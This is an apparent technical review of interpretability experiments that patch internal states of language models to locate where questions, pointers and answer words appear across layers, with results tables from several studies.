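For each combination, they drew 100 random pairs of prompts and patched the final-position state at every layer. On the stories with the uniform ending, patching Pythia-2.8b (32 layers) before layer 13 changed nothing. When they patched layer 15 or 16, the model answered the source question from the target story as accurately as it normally answers questions. When they patched layers after 27, it gave the source's own answer, with more than 80 per cent of the normal probability.

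These percentages are normalised. Alexandre Variengien explains in a blog post on the study that 0 stands for a model that answers a random question about the passage, and 1 for the model's usual probability of the correct answer. With three possible questions, the zero point is one third. If the model normally gives the correct answer a probability of 0.85, a normalised value of 70 per cent corresponds to

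$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.7\,(0.85 - \tfrac{1}{3}) \approx 0.70.$$

The zero point matters because random pairing often gives both prompts the same question. In those pairs, the patched model can give the "right" answer even if the patch has no effect.

The study summarises each curve with three layers:

- $L_1$ is the last layer at which the target's own answer keeps more than 80 per cent normalised probability (13 in Pythia-2.8b).
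- $L_2$ is the layer at which the source question transfers most strongly (16).
- $L_3$ is the first layer at which the source's own answer exceeds 80 per cent (27).

The paper's definitions pair $L_1$ with the source's answer and $L_3$ with the target's, which contradicts its results and its description of what the layers mean. The two labels appear to be swapped, so the list above follows the results.

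The relation may reach the final position before $L_1$, because later layers can overwrite an inserted question with the target's own. In Pythia-2.8b, the normalised accuracy for the source question jumped from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15. Such a sudden change would be surprising if the model processed the question entirely at the final position. Variengien and Winsor think most of this processing happens at the question's own tokens, and attention then carries the result to the final position. In the blog post, Variengien therefore describes $L_2$ as an interface between processing the question and retrieving the answer.

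### Other models and tasks

At the best layer for each combination, the source question transferred with at least 70 per cent normalised probability in 98 of the 106 combinations, and with more than 90 per cent in 56. Choosing the best layer raises these figures a little, but it could hardly produce 70 per cent if there were no effect.

On the stories with the uniform ending, every model had a range of layers with more than 80 per cent transfer, between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the network. The ranges looked the same in the Falcon models with and without instruction tuning. Llama 2 70b's best layer was between 39 and 43 of 80 on every task, while the best layer in other models depended more on the task. Falcon 40b did not share Llama 2 70b's pattern, and the study does not establish whether size or architecture explains it.

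A mixed dataset was used to test whether the transferred state depends on the form of the prompt. It included stories with the question at the beginning or the end, and both kinds of ending. The question still transferred when the source prompt asked it before the story and the target prompt asked a different question after the story. The state must carry something about the question's meaning that doesn't depend on where the question appears.

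Variengien and Winsor also used the transfer to protect a model from misleading text. For Pythia-12b, they added a Russian sentence naming another city to each story, repeated seven times. The model's accuracy on questions about the story's city fell to 15.5 per cent. Taking the $L_2$ state from a single clean prompt and inserting it into all the others raised the accuracy to 97.5 per cent. In Pythia-410m, with a different distractor, accuracy rose from 0 to 70.5 per cent.

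The same state worked in stories with many different cities, and the clean prompt's own answer was never a possible answer in those stories. This is good evidence that the state carried a reusable question. The result also suggests that a passage can affect the state that holds the question. In a reply to a comment on the blog post, Variengien guesses that the distractor changes the request from "find the city" to something like "find the word that follows this phrase", and that the patch restores the original.

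### The exception for induction

The transfer was weak in large models on the induction task. In this task, the prompt lists ten pairs of random strings, such as "etmNX:TzgIS", five times in different orders. It ends with the first half of a pair, which serves as the question, and the model has to produce the start of the second half.

In smaller models, this question did transfer, and at earlier layers than in the other tasks. Variengien and Winsor suggest that both steps are so simple that a large model performs them several times in parallel, with some heads bringing the string to the final position while others at the same layers already retrieve its partner. No single layer would then contain the question without part of the answer. They did not test this explanation, but it shows how a transfer could fail even if the model represents the question. The method finds that representation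 only if the model finishes processing the question before it starts retrieving the answer.

### Heads that work for only one city

The layers were similar across prompts, but the heads varied. In a closer study of Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor measured how much each attention head and MLP contributed directly to the logit of the correct answer. They replaced only the part of each component's output that goes straight to the logits, using its output on a prompt with a different question. They listed all components that accounted for more than 3 per cent of the total effect.

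On average, two prompts shared only 18 per cent of these components. Repeating the measurement on the same prompt with other replacement prompts gave an overlap of 83 per cent, so measurement noise explains little of the variation. Comparing only prompts with the same question raised the overlap to 23 per cent for questions about the city, 33 per cent for the character's name and 56 per cent for the time of day.

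Some heads contributed to the answer only when the city had a particular name. Head 3 in layer 20, for example, attended to Valencia and raised its logit, but had very little effect for other cities. If every story in the dataset took place in Valencia, a researcher could easily conclude that this head retrieves cities in general. A claim about a single head therefore needs data with randomised answers, and should include how often the head contributes as well as its average effect.

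Other studies also found that circuits, the sets of components that produce a behaviour, depend on the prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the task with John and Mary. The circuits depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on small changes in wording in Pythia-160M. When they gave Gemma-2 and other models the task in several languages, the circuits shared components, but the signals between them were often specific to a language. So even a head that appears in every circuit may not do the same thing in each.

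*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks and found that the components they shared were mostly MLP blocks, while attention heads were mostly specific to one task. This may be partly because an MLP block is much larger than an attention head.

Other evidence points to more stable heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two styles of prompting for the same task shared, on average, 73 per cent of a certain kind of head. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 18 per cent above because it covers only heads that were consistently active on correct answers.

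Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found 79 heads in Llama-3.3-70B, less than 2 per cent of the total, that help the model find items of a given category in a list, such as fruit. The heads hold the category in their queries, the vectors that determine what a head attends to. When the researchers inserted the queries from another prompt, the model chose the item that fitted that prompt's category in 86 per cent of cases. The same heads worked almost as well for people's professions (84 per cent), less well for nationalities (50 per cent) and hardly at all for rhymes (4 per cent). Cutting these heads off from the rest of the prompt reduced accuracy to 22.5 per cent, while accuracy was 99.6 per cent when random heads were cut off instead.

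These results are compatible with some heads working only for Valencia. The group of heads in Llama holds the request and uses it to select an item, while the study of Pythia measured which components write the answer into the logits. A model may well use a stable set of heads for selection and a changing set for the output. Whole layers are the safer unit for locating a relation, because the state at a layer includes the output of whichever heads were active.

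### Does the patched model work normally?

Variengien and Winsor checked whether the patched answers in Pythia-2.8b came from an accidental pathway. They used questions about the character's name as sources and questions about the season as targets. When they patched at layer 16, the model gave the name an average probability of 0.69 and the season almost none. They then put questions about the name in ordinary prompts with the same target stories, and compared the model's components in the patched and ordinary runs.

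After the patch, the heads attended to the name 7 per cent less and contributed 11 per cent less to its logit than in the ordinary prompts, while the MLPs contributed about 5 per cent more. The later layers therefore worked much as usual.

Copying only the attention patterns from the ordinary prompts was much less effective. Every head then attended to the story as if the question were about the name, but the name's probability reached only 0.14, and the contribution of the MLPs was 26 per cent lower. Variengien and Winsor speculate that the late MLPs lower the name's probability because the state still contains the question about the season, which patching the whole state removes.

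### The same order in recalled facts

The relation also comes before the answer when a model recalls a fact from its weights. In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) used about 3,500 subject-answer pairs from 22 relations, in prompts like "Given banana, the color of this food is". They added noise to the vectors for either the subject or the relation, then restored one state at a time.

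At the final position of Mistral-7B, restoring states in layers 0 to 3 had no effect. In layers 4 to 15, it helped if the noise had damaged the relation but not the subject. From layer 16 on, it helped in both cases. Llama-2-7B showed the same three stages, with the relation appearing at layer 9.

Noise can distort such maps, but a second experiment used none. Wang, Whyte and Xu replaced all final-position states from the first layer up to a chosen end layer with states from a source prompt about a different subject and relation. The table shows how often the model then applied the source relation to the target subject, and how often it repeated the source answer. The ranges cover ten relations.

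| Last layer replaced | Source relation, target subject (%) | Source answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–8 | 2–8 | 0 |
| 9–17 | 82–91 | 3–9 |
| 18–32 | 2–6 | 87–98 |

The patch rarely worked up to layer 8, although the first experiment had found an effect of the relation starting at layer 4. A likely reason is that later layers could still use the original relation in the target prompt. When the target prompt contained only a subject, such as "Given France,", and therefore no competing relation, inserting the relation states produced the right answer nearly as often as a full prompt did, except for a few difficult relations such as a company's chief executive.

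When the relation came before the subject, as in "Tell me that the capital of France is", the relation still took effect first, but by a smaller margin, so part of the gap may reflect which words are closest to the end of the prompt. The relation doesn't take effect first in every task. In grammatical tasks such as forming the past tense, the subject took effect first, starting at the first layer.

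Agarwal repeated the comparison on more recent models. The table shows the first layer at which patching transferred the relation, and the first layer at which it transferred the answer for a different entity. A transfer counted only if the patch succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time at two consecutive tested layers.

| Model | Number of layers | Relation | Answer for another entity |
|---|---|---|---|
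| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The relation took effect before the answer at every threshold from 20 to 50 per cent, but the size of the gap varied. At 50 per cent, the relation in Llama-3.2-3B took effect at layer 14 instead of layer 6, only 4 layers before the answer. The prompts included past tenses and comparatives, for which Wang, Whyte and Xu had found the opposite order. Agarwal's curves average over several kinds of prompt, so they could hide such an exception.

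The information about the entity was present in the model from the early layers, but it took effect at the final position only in later ones. In the early layers, patching the token "France" changed the answer in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, while patching the final position changed it in about 2 per cent.

### A transferred question or a transferred position

In reading comprehension, unlike in recall, which involves no passage, the inserted state can encode where in the passage to look. A researcher who recorded only the three outcomes from the start of this section could therefore mistake a transferred position for a transferred question.

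ORION's translation datasets have this problem because each one uses a single article and changes only the surnames. For example, the urban planner is always the fourth person in the article about climate change, so "the urban planner's name" and "the fourth name" are the same request. The stories are better because the order of their elements varies. A state that carried only a position would give the right answer only when the two stories happened to have the same order, so position alone can't explain the near-perfect transfer in Pythia-2.8b.

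The stories have a different weakness: their questions ask for a city, a name or a job, so a state that carried only the type of answer would be enough to find Valencia. The induction task avoids both problems because its answers are all random strings and their order changes. But this is the task where transfer was weak in large models, so ORION alone does not show how large models represent a relation between two answers of the same type.

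Sen Sharma and colleagues tested position directly in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They patched the states of the last two tokens between prompts with different lists and categories, for example from "find the fruit" to "find the vehicle". They tracked five words: the source answer, the target answer, the fruit in the target list, the item in the same place as the source answer, and a random item. When the question came after the list, patching at layers 30 to 55 made the fruit in the target list the top answer in about 70 per cent of cases. The logit of the item in the same place also rose, but less, and the random item's rose slightly. When they patched after layer 60, the model repeated the source answer. In this model, the patched states carried mainly the request, with some information about position.

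When the question came first, the fruit's logit still rose in the middle layers but never overtook the target's own answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues think the model can then mark each item as a match or not while it reads the list. To test this, they replaced the items' states with states from neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46 per cent with the question first, but stayed at 96 per cent with the question last. However, ORION's question-first stories showed strong transfer, and it is unclear whether the model, the task or the prompt accounts for the difference. It is safer to put the question after the passage when locating a relation at the final position.

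Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) later found a state that carried almost only the position. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, they gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 36 layers, a strip of panels that each contained a shape and a letter, and asked it to name the letter inside a particular shape, such as the star. The source and target prompts differed in both image and question, and each explanation predicted a different letter.

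Up to layer 20, patching the final token almost never changed the answer. At layers 23 to 29, the model gave the letter in the panel where the source answer had been, whatever shape that panel contained in the target image. From layer 30, it repeated the source's letter. If patching had transferred the question, the model would have given the letter inside the source's shape, but it did so in at most 6.2 per cent of cases at any layer. If both images had had the same shapes in the same places, that letter would also have been the one in the source panel, and patching would have seemed to transfer the question perfectly.

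The model held the request at an earlier token, the name of the shape in the question. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced only the queries of eight attention heads at this token, the model applied the source's request to the target image in 81 per cent of cases, giving the target's letter inside the shape named in the source question. The model had already turned the request into a location by the time information reached the final token. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a similar separation in text between a pointer and the content it leads to.

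A language model could do the same with a passage about Ann, because the question tokens can attend to the whole passage. The four-city pair separates the two possibilities, since "Lima" indicates the relation and "Rome" indicates the position. If "Rome" dominates at the middle layers of the final position, the next place to look for the relation is the question. Patching the whole state at the token "work" is uninformative in the early layers, because replacing "work" with "live" changes the question. Replacing only the queries of the attention heads at that token avoids this problem.

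Two further controls from Sen Sharma and colleagues are easy to adapt. The first uses source prompts whose list contains no correct answer, so there is no answer word or position to transfer. Inserting the queries from these prompts still worked in 80 per cent of cases. In the Ann example, the source passage would leave out where she works, but the question would still ask for it. The second control averages the source queries over several versions of the prompt, each with the correct item in a different place. The average keeps the request, which the versions share, and blurs the position. This slightly improved the transfer in the list task, which fits the finding that position had only a small influence there.

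## Finding the layers that hold the answer or point to it

Researchers can look for the answer by patching a constant-relation pair, such as the one in which both questions are about where Ann was born, but Oslo and Lima are swapped between the passages. If patching the final position at some layer changes the output from "Lima" to "Oslo", the inserted state may have carried either the word "Oslo" or a pointer to its place in the passage. If it carried a pointer, later layers would still have to bring "Oslo" from the target passage to the final position.

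### Patching into a passage that lacks the answer

Both explanations predict "Oslo" because the target passage contains that word. To separate them, researchers can patch the same source state into two target prompts, only one of which mentions Oslo:

- Source prompt: "Ann was born in Oslo, works in Lima and lives in Rome. Where was Ann born?"
- Target prompt with Oslo: "Ann works in Cairo, was born in Quito and lives in Oslo. Where was Ann born?"
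- Target prompt without Oslo: "Ann works in Cairo, was born in Quito and lives in Rome. Where was Ann born?"

| What the inserted state carries | Output with Oslo in the passage | Output without Oslo in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Oslo" | Oslo | Oslo |
| A pointer to the word "Oslo" | Oslo | Another city, because the pointer leads nowhere |
| A pointer to the first clause | Cairo | Cairo |
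| Only the relation, or nothing that matters | Quito | Quito |

If the model answers "Oslo" to the prompt that doesn't mention Oslo, the word must have come from the inserted state, because later layers can't have copied it from the passage. Entrainment favours the cities in the passage over Oslo, which makes this result more convincing.

If "Oslo" instead wins only when the passage mentions it, the state may have carried either a pointer or a trace of the word too weak to win without the boost from entrainment. Researchers can check for a trace by measuring whether the patch raises Oslo's logit when the passage doesn't mention it.

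In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues ran a test of this kind on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one target story, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the correct answer was "coffee". The source story used different drinks, and its correct answer was the first one, "tea". When the researchers patched the final position of Llama-3-70B-Instruct at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both prompts. The patched state had evidently carried a pointer to the first drink. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs, although the target story didn't mention tea.

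The story has only two drinks, so a patch that just broke the link to coffee could also have produced "beer". But the effect was consistent over many layers, and Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B when the stories had three characters and three drinks.

### Binding IDs and ordering IDs

The pointer idea grew out of research on binding, the way a model records which entity goes with which answer. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that models give an entity and its answer the same tag, called a binding ID. In one of their passages, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, so Alice and France would share one tag, and Bob and Thailand another. To answer a question about Bob, the model would retrieve the country with Bob's tag.

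They modelled the tag as a vector that the model adds to the state. For country $a$ in pair number $k$,

$$\text{state}(a, k) = f(a) + b(k),$$

where $f(a)$ represents the country and $b(k)$ the tag. By averaging over many passages, they estimated the difference between the two tags. They then used it to swap the tags of the two countries in LLaMA-30B. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 on questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 on questions about the second, as it should if the model now linked each person to the other's country. Swapping the people's tags too brought accuracy back to 0.97 and 0.99. Random vectors had almost no effect.

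This showed that a model can store the link between an entity and its answer separately from the answer word. But Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task in which the model used a mechanism other than tags.

The tags might be specific to the entities in the data. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a version of the swap that addresses this by estimating the vectors from half of the entities and testing them on the other half.

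In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found that the tags largely encode order of mention, which they named the ordering ID. Their passages listed the contents of seven boxes, for example coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M, then a map in Box H. In Llama-2-7B, they shifted the layer-8 state for Box Z by small steps along one direction. After one step, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone, and after two steps, the map. The steps didn't always match the order of the items exactly, and in this example a third step still gave the map instead of the next item.

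The ordering ID encodes an item's place in the sequence of items rather than its token position. When Dai and colleagues put filler words in front of the passage, every item moved to a later token, but the values along this direction stayed nearly the same. They did not study how the ordering ID depends on the relation, which matters when a passage states several relations about the same person.

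*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) identified attention heads in Llama-7B that could perform this kind of retrieval. Some heads detect or pass on positional information, and others use it to fetch the object.

### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

Order of mention explained the models' behaviour well when passages contained two or three groups of entities. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger wrote ten tasks for *Mixing Mechanisms*, with up to 20 groups per passage. In nine tasks, each group contains three entities, as in "John performed rock music on the piano". In the tenth, each group is an object and the box it is in.

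They distinguish three kinds of information that the final position could hold before the model retrieves the answer. Suppose the fourth group in a passage is "Tim loves tea" and the question is "What does Tim love?"

- **Positional:** The state holds the place of the group, here the fourth. Later layers take the answer from that group.
- **Lexical:** The state holds the entity in the question, "Tim". Later layers look for the group that contains Tim and take the answer from there.
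- **Reflexive:** The state holds a pointer to the answer word, "tea". Later layers look for "tea" in the passage and copy it.

In reflexive retrieval, the model follows a pointer to an answer it must already have identified. It takes this indirect route because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, the answer to "Who loves tea?" is "Tim", which comes before "tea" in the passage. The state at "Tim" therefore can't record that he loves tea, so searching for a name marked with "tea" would find nothing. But the state at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can follow when it reads "tea" again in the question.

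The researchers designed pairs of passages in which each kind of information leads to a different answer. In this example, the people love the following things:

| Place in the passage | Target passage | Source passage |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann: ale | Joe: ale |
| Second | Joe: jam | Ann: pie |
| Third | Pete: pie | Pete: jam |
| Fourth | Tim: tea | Tim: tea |

The target question asks what Tim loves (tea), and the source question asks what Ann loves (pie). After patching the final position, the model should answer "jam" if the state carried a position, because jam is second in the target passage. It should answer "ale" if the state carried "Ann", because Ann loves ale in the target passage. It should answer "pie" if the state carried a pointer to "pie", and "tea" if the patch had no effect.

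"Ale" corresponds to "Lima" in the four-city pair, since in both cases the model applies the source question to the target passage. "Pie" corresponds to "Oslo" and is ambiguous in the same way, because the state could have carried the word itself.

### How the mix depends on position

In gemma-2-2b-it, an instruction-tuned model with 26 layers, this information builds up at the final position in layers 16 to 18. From layer 19 on, patching mostly made the model repeat the source answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments on this model at layer 18, the last layer before retrieval.

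When the passage had 20 groups, position determined the answer almost completely if the patched state pointed to the first or last group. If it pointed to a group in the middle, position explained only about 20 per cent of the model's answers. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions but tended to come from groups close to the predicted position. The model seemed to represent the position only roughly, for example as "around the tenth group".

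Lexical and reflexive information was more precise, and it mattered most in the middle of the passage. The model relied mainly on reflexive information when the answer came first in its group, mainly on lexical information when it came last, and on both when it came between the two other entities.

These results suggest that a template's word order affects how the model retrieves the answer. In "Ann was born in Oslo", the city comes last, which favours lexical retrieval, while "Oslo is where Ann was born" should favour reflexive retrieval. A dataset that mixes the two wordings could therefore make it harder to tell what the final position holds.

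The weakness in the middle came mainly from the number of groups, not from the longer text that more groups require. When the researchers padded passages with fewer groups to the length of those with 20, the results stayed close to those without padding. In a passage with only a few clauses, such as the one about Ann, position should be a fairly reliable signal. However, those clauses differ in the relation rather than the person, and these tasks don't cover that case.

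The pattern held in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the tasks, and two of them did all ten. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also tested the positional account on gemma-2-2b-it, using one of the ten tasks. The account held at the start and end of the list but was much less accurate in the middle.

### A formula that combines the three

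Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised these results in a formula that predicts how strongly a patched model favours the answer from each group. If the patched state points to group $i_P$ by position, $i_L$ lexically and $i_R$ reflexively, the score of the answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_P\, \mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_R\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

The positional term is a bell curve centred on group $i_P$, so neighbouring groups also receive some support. Its width $\sigma$ depends on $i_P$. Each of the other two terms supports a single group, with a weight that depends on that group's place in the list.

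To fit and test the formula, the researchers patched gemma-2-2b-it 150 times for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three indices and averaged the resulting probabilities. They measured how closely the formula matched the model using Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical probability distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The table gives the results for the music task.

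| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as a single group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
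| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The 95 per cent agreement that the paper reports is the average for the full formula. The formula describes averages over many prompts, so this figure doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95 per cent of individual answers.

The paper contrasts this with an average of 0.44 for the older view that models use position alone. That comparison is a little unfair, since this version gives every neighbouring group a probability of zero. A bell curve with no other terms already reaches 0.69 to 0.84. The case for the lexical and reflexive mechanisms rests more on the remaining gap, and on the finding that removing either term worsens the results exactly where the theory predicts.

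The formula also leaves out an interaction the researchers observed. When the lexical and positional information pointed to groups close to each other, the lexical effect strengthened and the positional effect weakened.

### Separating a reflexive pointer from the answer

The answer "pie" could mean that the patched state contained either the word itself or a pointer to it. To find out which, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the source passage with "cod", which the target passage didn't mention. When they patched gemma-2-2b-it at layer 18, the model did not answer "cod". It used the positional information instead, and its answers were scattered around the predicted group as usual.

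This suggests a pointer, but a mechanism that suppresses words missing from the passage could also explain the result. To check, the researchers repeated the patch one layer later. The model then answered "cod", so no such mechanism was blocking that word.

They also kept "pie" in the target passage but blocked the final position's attention to it. When they patched at layer 18, the model no longer answered "pie" reliably, which is expected if later layers had to retrieve the word from the passage. When they patched at layer 19, blocking attention made no difference because the final position already held the word.

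A reflexive pointer could also make an answer probe score well before the model has retrieved the word, because a pointer to "Oslo" identifies the city as clearly as the word itself. A positional pointer wouldn't have this effect in a balanced dataset, where the answer's position doesn't predict the city. High probe accuracy at a layer where the missing-word test fails would therefore be a sign of reflexive retrieval.

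### The route through the question

Gur-Arieh and colleagues traced how the pointer reaches the final position in gemma-2-2b-it by blocking attention between selected tokens. In a question such as "Which box is the medicine in?", blocking the final position's attention to "medicine" in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98 to 37 per cent. When they also blocked attention to the token after "medicine", accuracy fell to 8 per cent. Most of the information therefore travels through the entity named in the question.

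The same method showed a difference between lexical and reflexive retrieval. When the question named a box and asked for its contents, the answer came first in its group, which favours reflexive retrieval. In layers 8 to 12, the researchers blocked attention from the box in the question to its earlier mention in the passage and to the token after that mention, and accuracy fell to 6 per cent. When the question named the object instead, accuracy stayed at 90 per cent even when they blocked the object's attention to every entity in the passage at every layer. The model can form a lexical signal from the word in the question alone, but it has to collect a reflexive pointer from the passage.

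Gandikota and colleagues identified 16 "relay heads" that carry the pointer from the question to the final token in Qwen3-VL-8B, the vision-language model that names letters inside shapes. Most of these heads are in layers 19 to 23. When the researchers blocked the heads' attention to the text, the model kept its correct answer in only 7.8 per cent of cases. When they instead blocked 16 random heads in the same layers, it kept its correct answer in 99.8 per cent.

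They also tested whether the relay heads are enough on their own. They resolved the source pointer at the word for the shape in one run, then let only the relay heads in an otherwise unedited run read it. The model followed the source pointer in 89.0 per cent of cases. An equivalent experiment on the passage about Ann would involve looking for heads at the final position that read from "born" or "Ann" in the question.

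### Finding the last layer before retrieval in other models

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, extended the three-way test to 22 instruction-tuned models. They used a missing-word test to choose each model's layer, taking the last one at which patching did not yet transfer a source answer that was absent from the target passage. Some of these layers came from earlier work on the same models.

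In Gemma-3 4B, the change was abrupt. At layer 23, the model still had to retrieve the answer, but at layer 24 the patched state contained it. The change was more gradual in Gemma-4 2B. Patching first had an effect at layer 19, the lexical share rose sharply at layer 24, and the answer was fully present from layer 30.

The jumps in Gemma-4 2B reflect its architecture. Most of its layers use local attention, which reaches only a limited number of preceding tokens. Every fifth layer, including layers 19, 24 and 29, uses global attention, which reaches the entire text. In such models, the global layers are a sensible first place to look for retrieval, especially if the passage is long.

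Architecture also influenced which kind of pointer the models used. Of the 22 models, 13 encode token positions in the same way at every layer, while nine vary the encoding or leave it out at some layers. Positional retrieval was the most common of the three types in all 13 models with uniform encoding, while either lexical or reflexive retrieval was the most common in each of the other nine. Among the answers that fitted one of the three types, positional retrieval accounted for 65 per cent in Qwen2.5-72B and 22 per cent in Gemma-4 2B.

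These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models with the same size and training settings. Limiting some layers to local attention did not make retrieval less positional. Removing the position encoding from the global layers as well roughly halved the ratio of positional to other retrieval, from 0.30 to 0.14. The accuracy of a probe for an item's place in the list also fell, from 94.8 to 82.7 per cent, while a probe for the object paired with the answer stayed at about 99 per cent.

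Depending on the model, between 6.5 and 43.2 per cent of answers matched none of the three types' predictions, and in Gemma-4 12B the patch had no effect in 40.3 per cent of cases. With 20 groups, many of the unexplained answers may come from positions near the predicted one, as they did in gemma-2-2b-it.

### Finding the layers that copy the word

Patching shows when the answer word is present at the final position, but not which layers brought it there. Since only attention can move information between tokens, researchers can find these layers by controlling the layers at which the final position can attend to the answer word. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base.

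They inserted 100 names, nearly all of famous people, into five templates. In one prompt, the speaker said that Einstein was their friend, asked for the friend's name and told the model to reply with nothing else. The other templates presented the name as a plain fact, on a badge, in a visitors' register, or in a list with an apple, a mouse and a flute. Half the names were one token long and half were two.

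One experiment tested which layers are necessary by removing attention to the name in eight neighbouring layers at a time. The researchers set the relevant weights to zero and left the others unchanged. This caused few or no errors in the first half of the model. It caused many in the second half, particularly just past the middle and at the end. Between these two regions, near layer 24, it caused almost none in four of the five templates.

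The other experiment tested which layers are sufficient, by making the name available in only one window of layers. It needed three runs:

1. Run the prompt with the name up to the start of the window, and save the state at the name.
2. Insert this state into a prompt that has an unrelated word in place of the name. Let the final position attend to it within the window, and save the final position's state at the end of the window.
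3. Insert that state into a fresh run of the prompt with the unrelated word, and let the model finish its answer.

He and colleagues used windows of 8, 10 and 12 layers. They counted an answer as correct if it referred to the right person, even by another name, such as "Albert" for "Einstein". Only windows in the second half of the model produced correct answers, and the best result came closer to full recovery as the windows grew. With eight layers, success peaked around layer 20, collapsed around layer 24 and then partly rebounded. With 12 layers, it was highest near the end of the model.

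Both experiments identify two groups of layers, one around layer 20 and one near the end. The groups' exact boundaries are uncertain because each window covers at least eight layers. Both groups are necessary, which suggests that neither is simply a backup for the other. If each could always copy the name by itself, removing one would do little harm.

The evidence that these layers are sufficient comes from an easier set of items. The experiment used only single-token names and four of the templates. It also blocked the tokens between the name and the final position from attending to the name, and excluded items for which this alone led to a wrong name or ungrammatical text. The result therefore applies to prompts in which the model can find the name without those tokens attending to it.

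In a variant with ten-layer windows, He and colleagues let the layers outside the window attend to the unrelated word that replaced the name. Success generally rose, although this change should have made the task harder. They conclude that early attention to this position helps later layers extract the name. Another possible reason is that zeroing attention weights makes the final position's state abnormal, and attending to some word makes it more normal.

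### What the surrounding tokens contribute

When the tokens after the name could not attend to it, the model often had trouble answering, even though the final position could still attend to everything. Almost half of its answers were another form of the right name, such as "George" for "Orwell". It had retrieved the person but not the exact word. The model could produce such answers only because the names are famous. If the passage introduced an unknown Ann, the model would have no surname to output instead.

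The friend and list templates also produced many completely wrong answers. In one case, the model answered "Mouse" when the name was Nobel. In these templates, the final position attended much less to the name in the late layers. Restoring this attention to its normal level made almost all answers refer to the right person again.

Letting the surrounding tokens attend to the name in only two layers greatly increased the number of exact answers, whether these were layers 5 and 6, 12 and 13, or 19 and 20. The earliest pair helped the most overall.

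These tokens might have stored a copy of the name that the final position could read. He and colleagues tested this by blocking the final position's attention to the name but not to the other tokens, and nearly all answers were wrong. Adding "a physicist" after "Einstein" produced clearly more correct answers, though most were still wrong. An incorrect profession or the phrase "a human" hardly helped. The surrounding tokens therefore generally seem to guide attention to the name without storing it, though a closely related description can hold some information about the person.

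For the passage about Ann, it would be better to block the final position's attention only to "Oslo" and not to the surrounding tokens, because the passage names several cities and the model needs those tokens to determine which one is Ann's birthplace. Blocking attention to a wrong answer, such as "Lima", in the same layers would be a useful control. If blocking either city has the same effect on Oslo's lead over the other cities, the layers are not specifically copying the answer.

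### The pointer comes before the word

The binding studies and the copying study examine different stages of the same process, since a model has to determine which word to copy before it can copy it. Wherever researchers have tested for both the pointer and the answer, the pointer appeared in an earlier layer. The table shows the last layer at which the final position held a pointer but not yet the answer, and the first layer at which it clearly held the answer.

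| Model | Number of layers | Task | Last layer with a pointer | First layer with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 26 | Groups of entities | 18 | 19 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | Letters in images | 29 | 30 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80 | Stories about beliefs | 52 | 57 |

For the text-only Qwen3-8B, Enouen and Galhotra identified layer 24 as the last layer before retrieval. The late group of copying layers fits this well, since it comes after the pointer is in place. The group around layer 20 is harder to explain, because it can't have contributed only a pointer. In the last run of the window experiment, as in the missing-word test, the prompt no longer contains the name, so a pointer would have nothing to point to.

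The two results can still be compatible. An eight-layer window that starts at layer 20 extends to layer 27, so the copying may have happened after layer 24. The prompts also differ in difficulty. With 20 groups of entities, the model has to work out which one the question is about, but it has little to decide when the prompt contains a single name, so copying could start earlier in that case. He and colleagues also used the base model, while Enouen and Galhotra used the instruction-tuned one. Running both tests on the same prompts and the same version of the model would show whether the results conflict.

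The help from the surrounding tokens also fits this order. After reading "Einstein is my friend", the model could mark the tokens after the name with information about where the friend's name is, and the final position could later use this to direct its attention. That would be a form of binding. But the copying experiments covered only one model and didn't test what kind of information these tokens carry.

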